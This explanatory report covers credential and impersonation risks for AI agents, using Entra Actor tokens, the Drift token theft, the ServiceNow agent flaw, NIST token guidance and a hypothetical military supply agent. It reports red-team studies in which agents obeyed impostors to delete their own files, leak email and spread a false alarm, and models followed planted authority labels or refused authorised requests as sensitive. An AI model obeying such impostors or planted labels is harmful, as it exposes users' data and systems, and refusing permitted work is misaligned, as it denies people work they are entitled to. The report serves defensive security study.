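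In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema traces the flaw to two weaknesses. Microsoft's services used internal credentials called Actor tokens to communicate with one another on a user's behalf, and a service that held one could claim to be acting for any user. An old interface to Entra's directory also did not check which customer the token came from. With a token from a test account, Mollema could have posed as a top administrator at almost any organisation that used Entra.

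An intruder could have read a customer's directory in this way without leaving a trace in the customer's logs. Each Actor token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it sooner. The customer's access rules did not apply to it. Changes to the directory usually left a record, but under a real administrator's name.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by 17 July. The company told The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse. Customers can do little to confirm this, because they had no record of who read their directories.

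It is uncertain whether government clouds were exposed. Mollema had no account on one, so he could not test it. These clouds sign tokens with their own keys, so an attack from the public cloud would probably have failed. Mollema thought an attack between two customers of the same government cloud would probably have worked, but called this speculation. The attacker would first have needed a foothold in that cloud, perhaps through a careless agency. Microsoft said it had applied the fix across its cloud but did not say whether the government versions had been vulnerable.

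Hardware modules would not have prevented this, because the Actor tokens were genuine and nobody had to steal a key. As in 2023, a service accepted a valid signature without checking where the token was supposed to work.

If the supply agent's account had been in an exposed directory, an intruder posing as an administrator could have added a new credential to the account. That credential would have kept working after Microsoft fixed the flaw, until someone noticed and removed it.

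Actor tokens also resemble the riskier of the two possible designs for GenAI.mil, a single powerful service account that identifies the user for each query. If the Pentagon chose that design, the War Data Platform would need independent proof that the named user had made the query.

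## The 2025 theft of access tokens from the Drift chat agent

In August 2025, intruders used stolen access tokens to copy customer records from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. The intruders took genuine tokens from Salesloft, the company that ran Drift, whereas Storm-0558 had forged its tokens two years earlier.

Drift answers visitors' questions and estimates how likely they are to buy something, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It can copy the information it collects into Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. Once someone at a company approves the connection, Drift can use an OAuth token to reach that company's Salesforce records without anyone logging in each time.

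Google told The Hacker News that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations. The number that lost data may be lower, because the intruders failed to get into at least one of their targets. By the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that they were involved, including more than 20 cybersecurity vendors.

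### How one break-in reached hundreds of companies

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, to investigate. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruders had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing and building code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated jobs and looked for secrets. They then entered the Amazon cloud account that hosted Drift and took the tokens for customers' connections.

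*The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by the security firm SpecterOps, points out that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so the safety of the Amazon account depended on that of the GitHub account. This fits Mandiant's finding that the intruders copied secrets. But CyberScoop noted that Salesloft's September update did not explain how they had entered either account.

Each customer had given Drift access only to its own records. But Salesloft held every customer's tokens, so a single break-in gave the intruders a way into hundreds of other companies. SpecterOps argues that these customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without realising it.

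They also could do little to check how safe that cloud was. Sam Curry, security chief at Zscaler, one of the victims, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. A questionnaire can show a supplier's policies but is unlikely to reveal an intruder already reading the supplier's code.

### The intruders bypassed the AI model

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, described how the intruders copied its support cases (Cloudflare, 2025). On 12 August they logged in to its Salesforce system with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next two days they counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 16 August they returned to count the support cases. The next day they logged in from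 a different internet address and copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes.

The intruders sent all these queries directly to Salesforce. No victim or investigator describes a manipulated conversation with Drift. The intruders impersonated the agent, using the standing access that companies had given it.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, found that Drift's permissions in Salesforce went far beyond what a chatbot needs. A program that records sales leads has little reason to read every support case.

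From 8 to 18 August, the intruders exported large volumes of data from many other companies, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruders then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google's researchers concluded that the intruders mainly wanted credentials.

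### Why the queries looked normal and what gave them away

Obsidian Security explains that requests made with the stolen tokens appeared to Salesforce to come from Drift, an application the customer had already approved. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) makes a similar point about another group, which telephoned staff and talked them into approving a malicious application. That application could look like a trusted integration because Salesforce had issued its tokens. Companies also tend to monitor their employees' logins more closely than the access delegated to applications, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

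But the intruders sent the Drift queries from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Drift normally connected from a known set of internet addresses, and Salesloft told its partners to treat a successful login from anywhere else as suspect. The labels that the intruders' software sent to identify itself were another clue, and one described the program as a fetcher for multiple organisations.

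After stealing Cloudflare's data, the intruders tried to hide the theft by deleting the export job 24 seconds after it finished. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed what had happened from other logs that survived. Larsen and colleagues also found that deleting the jobs had not affected the logs.

These traces were more useful for investigating the thefts than for stopping them. Zscaler received its first alert about unfamiliar addresses a week after the campaign had ended. Cloudflare was notified on 23 August, six days after it lost its data. Elastic, a software company, received no notification and discovered its exposure by checking after Salesloft's disclosure.

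### Shutting off the stolen tokens

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens for Salesforce and the refresh tokens that a program uses to get new ones. According to the FBI, this ended the intruders' access to Salesforce through Drift.

Salesloft at first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a related product, and used them on 9 August to read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens too. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with fixed API keys had to cancel the keys themselves.

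Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Salesforce also temporarily disconnected Salesloft's other products as a precaution, although investigators had found no sign of misuse of those products.

### What limited the losses

Okta, which sells login services, also used Drift but lost nothing. It had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved addresses, so the intruders' attempts to use Okta's token failed. Okta calls this the most important control that prevented a breach in *The Salesloft incident* (2025). The company has a commercial interest in telling this story, but it found that the failed attempts matched the addresses and other signs of the intrusion that Google had published.

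Zscaler had no such protection. It lost customers' names and contact details, product licence information and the text of some support cases. It had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but had left the token active and planned to retire it by the end of August. SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, also suffered a breach, apparently because nobody had deactivated its token when the contract ended, according to Trend Micro.

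Restricting which addresses can connect should be easier for software than for people, because a program usually connects from the same few places. Drift's addresses were available before the attack, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). But Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up the restrictions can take days or weeks of testing, and many cloud services don't offer them.

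Address restrictions might not have stopped the intruders, who had been inside the Amazon account that hosted Drift and might have been able to send queries from an approved address. Okta recommends key-bound tokens as a further protection.

Okta saw only a short burst of attempts, and Bradbury suspects that the intruders ran one script against all their targets. Criminals with hundreds of other tokens to try had little reason to persist with Okta, but a foreign intelligence service that wanted a particular unit's records probably would keep trying.

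The benefit of narrower permissions is harder to judge, because none of these victims reported giving Drift a narrow scope in Salesforce. Two of them had less data exposed for other reasons. Dynatrace, a software company, did not use Salesforce for support cases, and the intruders could reach only business contact information. Elastic's exposure was limited to one inbox that it had connected to Drift Email, and the token may have allowed the intruders only to read it. But a few emails in that inbox contained credentials that might still have worked, so Elastic had to warn the customers concerned.

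### From stolen text to other systems

Customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste a password or key into the request. When Cloudflare searched the text the intruders had copied, it found 104 API tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

The intruders had already tried a credential of this kind on 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system. It was a token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer, and it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it, but suggests they might have found it in data from another Drift customer.

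A criminal group called ShinyHunters later claimed to have used the stolen data to break into Telus Digital, which runs call centres and other customer support for businesses. The group said it had found Telus's Google cloud credentials in the data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It then downloaded a database, searched it for more credentials and moved on to other systems, according to TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach*. Telus has confirmed a breach, but this account of how it happened comes from ShinyHunters.

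Intruders may also have used the stolen Drift tokens to reach a second supplier that held tokens of its own. Gainsight, which makes customer-management software, was reportedly a victim of the Drift campaign. In October 2025, intruders began using tokens stolen from Gainsight to enter its customers' Salesforce systems. Google's researchers thought more than 200 of these systems might be affected, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*.

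Suppliers were still losing tokens in 2026. In June, a breach at Klue, a business-intelligence platform, affected at least five cybersecurity firms through their Salesforce connections (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*).

### If a contractor ran the supply agent

Suppose a contractor ran the supply agent for forty military bases and kept each base's token on the contractor's own servers. Intruders who broke into those servers could read all forty stock databases. They could also submit transfer orders, whereas the published accounts of the Drift campaign describe only the copying of data.

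A base could do little about the contractor's security, but it could limit the token to the records the agent needs and have the stock database refuse connections from any machine except the agent's server. It could also revoke the token on the day the contract ends.

Intruders abroad could not use the copied tokens on a closed network until they found a way in. The contractor's development work might give them one, because the contractor might write some of the agent's code on an ordinary commercial network even if the finished agent ran on a secret one. Intruders who controlled the code repository, as they did at Salesloft, could tamper with the next software update and wait for someone to install it on the secret network.

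Once intruders were inside the network, the contractor's collection of tokens would be as dangerous as Salesloft's. Address restrictions would not help if the intruders controlled the agent's server. Repair notes and help-desk tickets on the network might also contain passwords for neighbouring systems that the intruders could reach from there.

Revoking the tokens would also be a harder decision. While Drift was offline, companies lost a chat window on their websites and some sales tools. Cutting off the supply agent could delay spare parts at all forty bases, so commanders might hesitate even while the intruders were still active. The decision would be easier if each base had another way to order parts and had practised using it.

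## Posing as an agent's user: the ServiceNow flaw and tests on chat agents

An intruder who poses as one of an agent's users gets the agent to act for them, whereas the thieves who took Drift's tokens bypassed the agent. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, reported that an outsider could pose as a user on ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for IT support and other internal requests. The outsider needed only the user's email address and a secret that was the same in every customer's system. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the flaw as CVE-2025-12420.

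### One secret for every customer

Employees can use ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, for example to order equipment or file a support ticket. To verify that each message comes from an approved chat service, ServiceNow requires the service to present a secret, which works like a password. To work out which employee wrote the message, it matches the sender's chat account to a ServiceNow account, a step known as account linking. It then carries out the request with that account's permissions.

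Both checks were weak in the connections that ServiceNow later added for outside AI agents. The secret never changed and was the same for all customers, so anyone who learned it could pass the first check on any system where these connections were active. The second check required only an email address, without a password or a second factor such as a code from the user's phone.

The intruder therefore did not have to steal anything from the person they posed as, whereas a thief who copies the token in an officer's browser must first gain access to the officer's computer. A strong password and a smart card did not make a ServiceNow administrator any harder to impersonate, because the system never required the intruder to present them.

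### An agent that could create any record

AppOmni rated the risk from the impersonation alone as "relatively minimal". An impostor could write to the IT support staff in an administrator's name and ask them to set up an account. But their replies went to a preset address that the impostor did not control, and the staff would have had to believe the message.

ServiceNow supplied its customers with an example AI agent that could create records in any table of the database, including those that hold user accounts and their roles. An outsider posing as an administrator could therefore have the agent create a new account with full administrative rights, without having to fool any staff. Costello demonstrated that this worked. The intruder could then log in normally with the new account and would no longer need the flaw.

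Customers who had never used the example agent were exposed too. An agent could run as long as it was switched on, even if nobody had deployed it to a chat channel. Costello told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because they all received the agent by default.

Idle agents on GenAI.mil could pose a similar risk even if they have no credentials of their own to steal. The ServiceNow agent also worked with its user's permissions, but it gave an impostor a powerful tool that the organisation had forgotten about.

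The agent asked for confirmation before it created each record, but it asked the person in the conversation, who was the impostor and could simply agree. Human approval would have helped only if the request had gone to somebody else.

AppOmni calls the ServiceNow flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company sells protection for ServiceNow agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the official ratings are also close to the maximum of 10. ServiceNow scored the flaw at 9.3, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8 on an older version of the scale, according to GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026).

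### A quick fix and no known attacks

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and sent patches to customers who run the software themselves, according to The Hacker News (2026). ServiceNow also replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. The flaw became public on 12 January 2026.

Red Hot Cyber reports that ServiceNow said it was not aware of any attack on its customers using the flaw. CISA's assessment of 14 January also lists no exploitation. But an attack could have been easy to miss. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether the user was an impostor. An investigator would have to notice an unfamiliar internet address in a different log, or a new account with an outside email address.

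Customers who run their own copy and never installed the patch may still be vulnerable. In November 2026, an automated statistical forecast in GCVE's record put the chance that someone would try to exploit the flaw within a month at about 53%. The forecast does not mean that anyone has seen an attack.

ServiceNow has since had other security problems, which are easy to confuse with this one. In June 2026, someone apparently abused a different bug to reach customers' data, according to *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026). In August, the company patched three more maximum-severity flaws, two of which allowed an attacker to run code (Arghire, 2026, *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*).

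The US Army also runs its service-management platform on ServiceNow, under a contract worth up to $432 million over five years, according to *ACC-RI IT team establishes Army Enterprise Agreement for ServiceNow* (Urbaniak, 2023). In September 2025, the federal government's purchasing agency announced discounts on ServiceNow products with AI agent features, including versions for IL5 systems (GSA, 2025). It is unclear whether any military system ran the vulnerable software. On a closed network, only someone already inside could have used the flaw, but an insider would have found every colleague's email address in the directory.

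### Linking a chat account to a person

Suppose the base lets officers message the supply agent from a chat app. To link an officer's chat account to their base account safely, the base could send the officer from the app to its own login page, where the officer signs in with a smart card. The system would then store the chat account's permanent ID number with the officer's verified identity and treat later messages from that number as the officer's. Someone who knew only the officer's email address could not complete the link.

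AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor at this stage and concludes that it would have stopped the ServiceNow attack before any agent was involved. It prefers an authenticator app to codes sent by text message, because criminals can take over a phone number. It also warns that selecting the stricter setting on ServiceNow is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also contain code that demands and checks the second factor. An administrator who overlooks the script could wrongly believe the protection is on.

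The chat service also needs its own credential, and each base should have a different one. A leak at one base would then not expose the others, and that base could replace its credential without interrupting work elsewhere.

Even if the officer linked the chat account carefully, a thief who takes over the account a month later will be sending messages from the right ID number. The base could limit this risk by asking for the smart card again every day, or by requiring the card's signature on each large order. It should also delete the link when the officer moves to another post, or the old account will keep its authority over the squadron's supplies.

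AppOmni also advises organisations to review agents before deploying them and to switch off those nobody needs. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents idle for more than 90 days. These measures would reduce what an impostor could do, but would not make impersonation harder.

### Chat agents and false owners

If the surrounding system does not establish who is writing, the model has to guess. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to trick or break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an AI model to chat, email and other tools. Each had its own virtual machine and an owner, the person who had set it up. The agents could run commands and edit their own instruction files. Four used the model Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's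 Claude Opus 4.6.

The researchers looked for failures and did not measure how often they occur. OpenClaw was at an early stage, and the researchers gave the agents far more freedom than a military system should allow.

A researcher on the chat service Discord asked an agent called Ash for private information about other people, and Ash refused. The researcher then posed as Ash's owner, Chris, by changing their display name, and asked again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account's permanent Discord ID number had not changed.

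The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the display name and followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The impostor also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access to it. Several other researchers had earlier tried and failed to pose as the owner, so a defender who tested the agent only a few times might have concluded it was safe.

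The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent ID number into the agent's instructions. That would give the model something reliable to check the sender against, at least on Discord, but the model would still have to check every time. Ordinary software could run the check before the message reached the model, and would do so in new channels too.

After the two weeks, another researcher posed as Chris in the same way. The impostor described an invented emergency, accused a named person of planning violence and told Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could not because of an unrelated suspension. If a military agent could message a whole command, an impostor could use it to spread a false order or alarm quickly.

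A researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, and claimed to be their owner, Andy. The email said that a thief had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts and that the agents should stop listening to the "fake Andy". Both agents identified this as attempted manipulation and refused.

Shapira and colleagues criticized how the agents reached the right answer. The email said Andy's Discord account had been stolen, and the agents checked this by asking that same account. They accepted Andy's reply that nothing was wrong, though a thief would have said the same. The agents then treated their agreement with each other as further support, even though both had relied on the same account.

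The agents also rejected the other proofs the impostor offered, such as a photograph. Doug's reason, that the sender controlled those proofs, was sound. But rejecting them would have left a real owner who had lost both accounts with no way to regain control. A base would need a recovery route outside the chat system, such as a visit to the office that issues smart cards.

Ash ran on Kimi, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude. The results do not show that Claude is better at detecting impostors, because the attacks were different. The impostor who fooled Ash had the right display name, but the one who emailed Doug and Mira wrote from a strange address.

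### Agents obeyed people who were not their owners

Often the researchers did not need to pose as the owner. Doug and Mira listed, created and moved files on their servers for a researcher they had no reason to obey. After another researcher told Ash a story about an urgent problem, Ash gave that person a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine of them.

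The agents seem to have judged requests mainly by how suspicious they looked. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but supplied the entire email that contained it. Another researcher tried more than a dozen versions of fake administrator tags and configuration commands. The agent replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority", and none of the attempts worked.

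This is a poor defence against someone who knows how the organisation works. A spy who wanted to know which aircraft a squadron could fly would ask the supply agent how many fuel pumps were in stock, as officers do every week, rather than send it an administrator tag.

### Answering questions does not prove identity

A model might try to identify someone by asking questions that only the right person could answer. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested this on ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They told each model, without evidence, that they were one of its developers, and none of the five accepted the claim. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to write a test that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user.

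Claude refused because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but said that good answers would show only knowledge, and it concluded that it could not verify the claim. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote tests, marked the answers and accepted the claim. The answers combined public information with detailed engineering explanations that Abbas and Xu had prepared elsewhere. Some questions were about secrets that the models could not have checked, such as the names of undisclosed datasets.

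The verdict did not give Abbas and Xu any new access in the areas they tested. According to replies from Qwen and Mistral, it changed nothing about what a user could see or do, and Llama still refused to reveal server names or keys. But a model's statement about its own permissions is weak evidence, and the models did not control any tools. The danger would be greater if an agent saved "this user is a developer" in its memory and another program later relied on that record. Abbas and Xu conclude that nothing said in a conversation should create or change a user's identity or permissions.

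Military staff already use shared knowledge to decide whether a caller is genuine. An AI supply agent that did the same might ask an unfamiliar user what the squadron ordered last month. An intruder who had copied the stock records could answer more accurately than the officer they were impersonating.

### Telling the model who is asking

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the code of four programs for running agents, OpenClaw and three related ones. None of the four gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do, so the model has to guess. One of them, IronClaw, keeps such an identifier internally but drops it before the message reaches the model. OpenClaw's developers treat the missing information as a design choice because they intend OpenClaw as a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That is reasonable for a program on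 someone's own computer, but a supply agent has many users with different permissions.

The researchers then tested whether ten models would make good decisions when given the missing information. They wrote 135 pairs of scenarios set in an invented consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contained the same request, but it was authorised in only one. In some pairs, for example, one user had permission to see a file and the other did not. A model passed only if it carried out the authorised request and refused the unauthorised one.

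| What the test provided | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identities or permissions | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| Verified identities and permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus a program that blocks unauthorised actions | 100% | 63% | 63% |

In the first row, the two halves of each pair looked identical to the model, so it could pass only by chance. The second row shows that models use reliable information about identity when they have it. They still let through one unauthorised request in seven, which is too many for a system that orders ammunition. The researchers calculated the last row from the second, assuming that the blocking program never makes a mistake.

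Models failed to complete more than a third of authorised requests, and blocking does not help with this. In 22% of a sample of these failures, the model refused because the material was sensitive, even though the user was allowed to see it. Some of the other failures came from the test's limit of five turns, and excluding those, the completion rate was about 67%. A busy unit could end up loosening its controls if its agent often refuses legitimate orders.

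The ten models varied widely. Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of unauthorised requests, even with full information. GPT-5.4 and three others refused nearly all of them but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorised ones. All the models date from the first months of 2026 or earlier, and current models may well do better. A better model would still need the surrounding system to supply the user's identity, because anyone can type a name into a message.

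The system also has to deliver that information through a channel that outsiders cannot write to. Siu and colleagues placed false labels inside documents to indicate a trusted author or an extra permission. The models had instructions to ignore such labels but followed them in 25 of 300 runs.

SudoBench assumes that the system has identified the user correctly, which ServiceNow failed to do. A program that blocked unauthorised actions would have let the impostor's request through, because the system had recorded the sender as an administrator, and administrators may create accounts.

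A model can sometimes catch an impostor who gets past the login, because it can assess whether a request is unusual. A sudden request to give full rights to an account with an outside email address should be checked, even if it appears to come from an administrator. A model might also catch a thief who has stolen an officer's session and passed every other check. If the thief ordered six hundred fuel pumps, the supply agent could hold the order and alert the depot. An order for six, the officer's usual quantity, would not look unusual.

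## Tokens that expire quickly and work only for their owner: NIST's draft guidance

A stock database that takes ordinary bearer tokens will accept either the supply agent's original token or a copy of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written guidance for federal agencies and cloud companies on making tokens harder to forge and stolen ones less useful. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) set out the draft in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (IR 8587), and NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September.

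Storm-0558's theft of government email in 2023 and the SolarWinds campaign, discovered in December 2020, prompted the work. The SolarWinds intruders got in through a software supplier, took over login servers and forged statements that let them skip multifactor login. An executive order of January 2025 required NIST to write guidelines on managing cloud providers' tokens and keys, and a later order kept that requirement, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*.

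The guidance is voluntary unless a government policy or contract requires it. NIST wrote it under a law that does not cover national security systems, a category that includes all classified military networks. The category excludes some routine logistics software, so the guidance might apply to an unclassified supply agent but not to the same agent on a secret network. However, the National Security Agency helped with the draft, and a military command is free to adopt the same measures.

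The final version applies to the signed tokens that AI agents use, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*. It does not cover the wider risks of giving agents access, for which NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines.

### What NIST asks of agencies and cloud providers

Galluzzo and Regenscheid divide the work between the cloud company and the agency that buys its services. In their example, the company issues and signs the tokens and protects the signing keys. The agency decides who may use which application and protects its applications' secrets. A base that rents an excellent login service could therefore still expose its AI agent's private key by leaving it in a readable file.

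The draft also asks cloud companies to let agencies adjust how long tokens last, and to tell them about any limits on revoking a token already in use. Agencies need to know these limits before an attack because they affect what must be shut down during one.

According to Mascellino, the final version limits the lifetime of access and identity tokens to an hour. Systems must reject expired tokens, and nobody may write a token to a log. Signing keys must stay in hardware or other isolated storage for all but the least sensitive systems. A key that is valid outside a federally authorised environment must not sign tokens inside one.

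That last rule addresses the fault that let Storm-0558 open government mailboxes with a key from Microsoft's consumer system. The stolen key was also seven years old. NIST now wants organisations to replace signing keys at least every 90 days on high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most harm, and at least once a year on others.

The draft had tied these periods to how many customers relied on a key. It recommended 30 days for a cloud key that served several customers and a year for a key on an agency's own premises. The change loosened the limit for some shared cloud keys and tightened it for an agency's own high-impact systems. Ninety days is still a long time for an intruder to hold a signing key, so agencies that replace keys on a schedule still need to detect theft.

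Every token must also name its audience, the service it is for, and a service must reject any token that does not name it. The supply agent currently presents one token to both the stock database and the ordering system. If it used a separate token for each, a thief who copied the database's token could read stock records but could not order anything.

### Shared and long-lived keys

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* criticised the way many organisations give credentials to agents. A fixed API key is often the quickest way to get a trial agent working, but it does not prove who is using it and usually gives access to all of a service's functions. People often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

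Some people give an agent their own login, so nobody can tell its actions from theirs. Sharing one key among several agents causes a similar problem, and canceling that key stops all of them.

Many organisations also run agents that exist only for a short task, but some do not realise that the agents' credentials should expire when the task ends. An agent that takes ten minutes to compile a stock report does not need a key that lasts 90 days, and a thief who steals the key might use it long after the report is finished.

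The post is based on public comments and conversations with companies and gives no figures. The survey by Otsuka and colleagues suggests that shared keys are common in business, though the Pentagon's rules on separate identities may make them rarer on military networks.

### How many calls a stolen credential allows

Suppose the supply agent makes one call every two seconds, day and night, which is 30 calls a minute. A thief who stole its credential at the moment of issue, and worked at the same pace, could make this many calls before it expired:

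| Credential | Lifetime | Calls before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 90 days | 3,888,000 |
| Token at NIST's limit | 1 hour | 1,800 |
| Shorter token | 5 minutes | 150 |

A thief who stole the token at a random moment would get about half as many on average. A one-hour token cuts the total by a factor of 2,160, and a five-minute token cuts it by another factor of 12.

A thief can work faster than the agent does, however. The intruders who used Drift's tokens copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough. But they had spent five days exploring the system first, and with short-lived tokens they would have needed a new one for each visit. Short lifetimes therefore do more to prevent long exploration than to prevent a single quick theft. A cap on how many records the agent can read per minute would help against quick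 theft.

The calculation also assumes that the thief cannot renew the token. The supply agent renews its token with its private key, and other agents use a refresh token. A thief who copies the agent's private key or refresh token can get a new five-minute token 288 times a day. Over 90 days, that makes 25,920 tokens with 150 calls each, or 3,888,000 calls, the same number as with the fixed key.

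Short lifetimes therefore help only if the means of renewal is harder to steal than the token. It often is, because the agent sends its token to every system it uses, and any of them might accidentally record it. A refresh token goes only to the issuer, and a private key doesn't have to leave the agent's machine. But an intruder who breaks into that machine may find the token and the means of renewing it in the same folder.

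For refresh tokens that software uses, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend extra safeguards, such as accepting them only from registered devices and watching for signs of theft. An issuer can also replace the refresh token each time the agent uses it. If a thief uses a stolen copy first, the agent will later present a token that has already been replaced, and the issuer can tell that two parties hold it. This method works only if the agent is still running, because an abandoned agent would never present its old token.

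If an officer approved each new token, a base could avoid storing any means of renewal. But with five-minute tokens, the officer would get 96 requests in an eight-hour shift. NIST warns that people who see too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking, and intruders already exploit this by sending employees repeated login prompts.

### How a key-bound token stops a thief

Key-bound tokens are designed so that a copy is useless from the start. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published two common ways to build them.

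The newer is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023. The agent signs a fresh statement for every request. For the supply agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When it logs in to the issuer and asks for a token, it also sends a proof. This is a short statement that contains the public key and carries a signature made with the private key.
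3. The issuer checks the signature, puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token and signs the token.
4. Each time the agent calls the stock database, it sends the token with a new proof. This proof states the address and type of the request, the time and a unique number. It also contains a fingerprint of the token.
5. The database checks the token as usual. It then checks the signature on the proof and confirms that the key behind it matches the fingerprint in the token.

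A thief who has copied only the token fails at step 5, because signing a valid proof requires the agent's private key. If the thief signed a proof with their own key, the signature would be genuine, but the key would not match the fingerprint. The thief also cannot change the fingerprint, because that would invalidate the issuer's signature on the token.

A thief might instead copy a whole request, including its proof. The proof works only for a short time and only for the address and type of request specified in it. If the database also records each proof's unique number, it will reject a second use. That check matters for orders because a DPoP proof does not cover the contents of the request. A thief who intercepted a fresh proof before it reached the ordering system might be able to attach it to a different order. Encryption between the agent and the ordering system is meant to prevent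 such interception.

The other method, which the IETF published as RFC 8705 in 2020, uses certificates. The agent and the issuer connect over an encrypted link, and each presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the token. The agent later opens the same kind of link to the stock database, proves again that it holds the private key, and sends the token. The database checks whether the agent's certificate matches the fingerprint in the token.

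A thief can copy the agent's certificate, which is public, but cannot complete the connection without the private key. If the thief connects with a different certificate, the database may receive the token but will then find that the fingerprints do not match.

The certificate method might suit the Pentagon, which already issues certificates to software. The main difficulty is that large networks often decrypt traffic at a gateway, to inspect it or distribute it among servers. The encrypted link then ends there, so the database doesn't receive the agent's certificate unless the gateway reliably passes on the details. DPoP avoids this problem because the agent sends the proof with the request, but developers must add the signing and checking to each program.

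An issuer can bind refresh tokens to a key in the same way. This removes much of the renewal problem, because a thief would also need the private key to use a stolen refresh token. NIST says that methods such as DPoP "can mitigate many token theft scenarios" for both people and software.

### Cancelling a token already in use

Revocation often takes effect late because a service that checks tokens by their signatures does not check each one with the issuer. Suppose the issuer gives the supply agent a one-hour token at 09:00 and a thief copies it. Base staff discover the theft at 09:10 and tell the issuer to revoke the agent's access. The issuer refuses to renew the token, but the stock database has no record of the revocation and accepts the token until it expires at 10:00. At one call every two seconds, the thief can make another 1,500 calls. If tokens lasted five minutes, the stolen one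 would stop working within five minutes of the revocation.

One stolen login can lead to many access tokens for different services, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that revoking all of them immediately may be technically impossible. They want issuers that suspect a theft to immediately end the session and refuse to renew its tokens. The remaining tokens then expire soon because their lifetimes are short.

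The stock database could instead check every call with the issuer. Revocation would then take effect immediately, but a single agent would generate 1,800 checks an hour, and whenever the issuer was down, the database would have to refuse calls or accept unchecked tokens. As a compromise, the database could download a list of revoked tokens every minute or so. The draft mentions an IETF proposal for such lists and another for revoking all of a user's tokens together. Both were still unfinished when NIST published the draft.

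Existing software may also need work. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, January 2026) compared the draft with Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server. Automatic replacement of signing keys, which NIST recommends, appeared to be planned for Keycloak but not yet built.

In an emergency, the administrators of the base's database and ordering system can block the agent's account directly, without relying on the issuer. This option is cruder and requires knowing every system the agent uses, which is easier for a supply agent with two connections than for one with twenty.

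### An intruder on the agent's own machine

Binding the token to the supply agent's private key does not help if the agent keeps that key in an ordinary file. An intruder who controls the agent's server can copy both the key and the token and pass every check from another machine.

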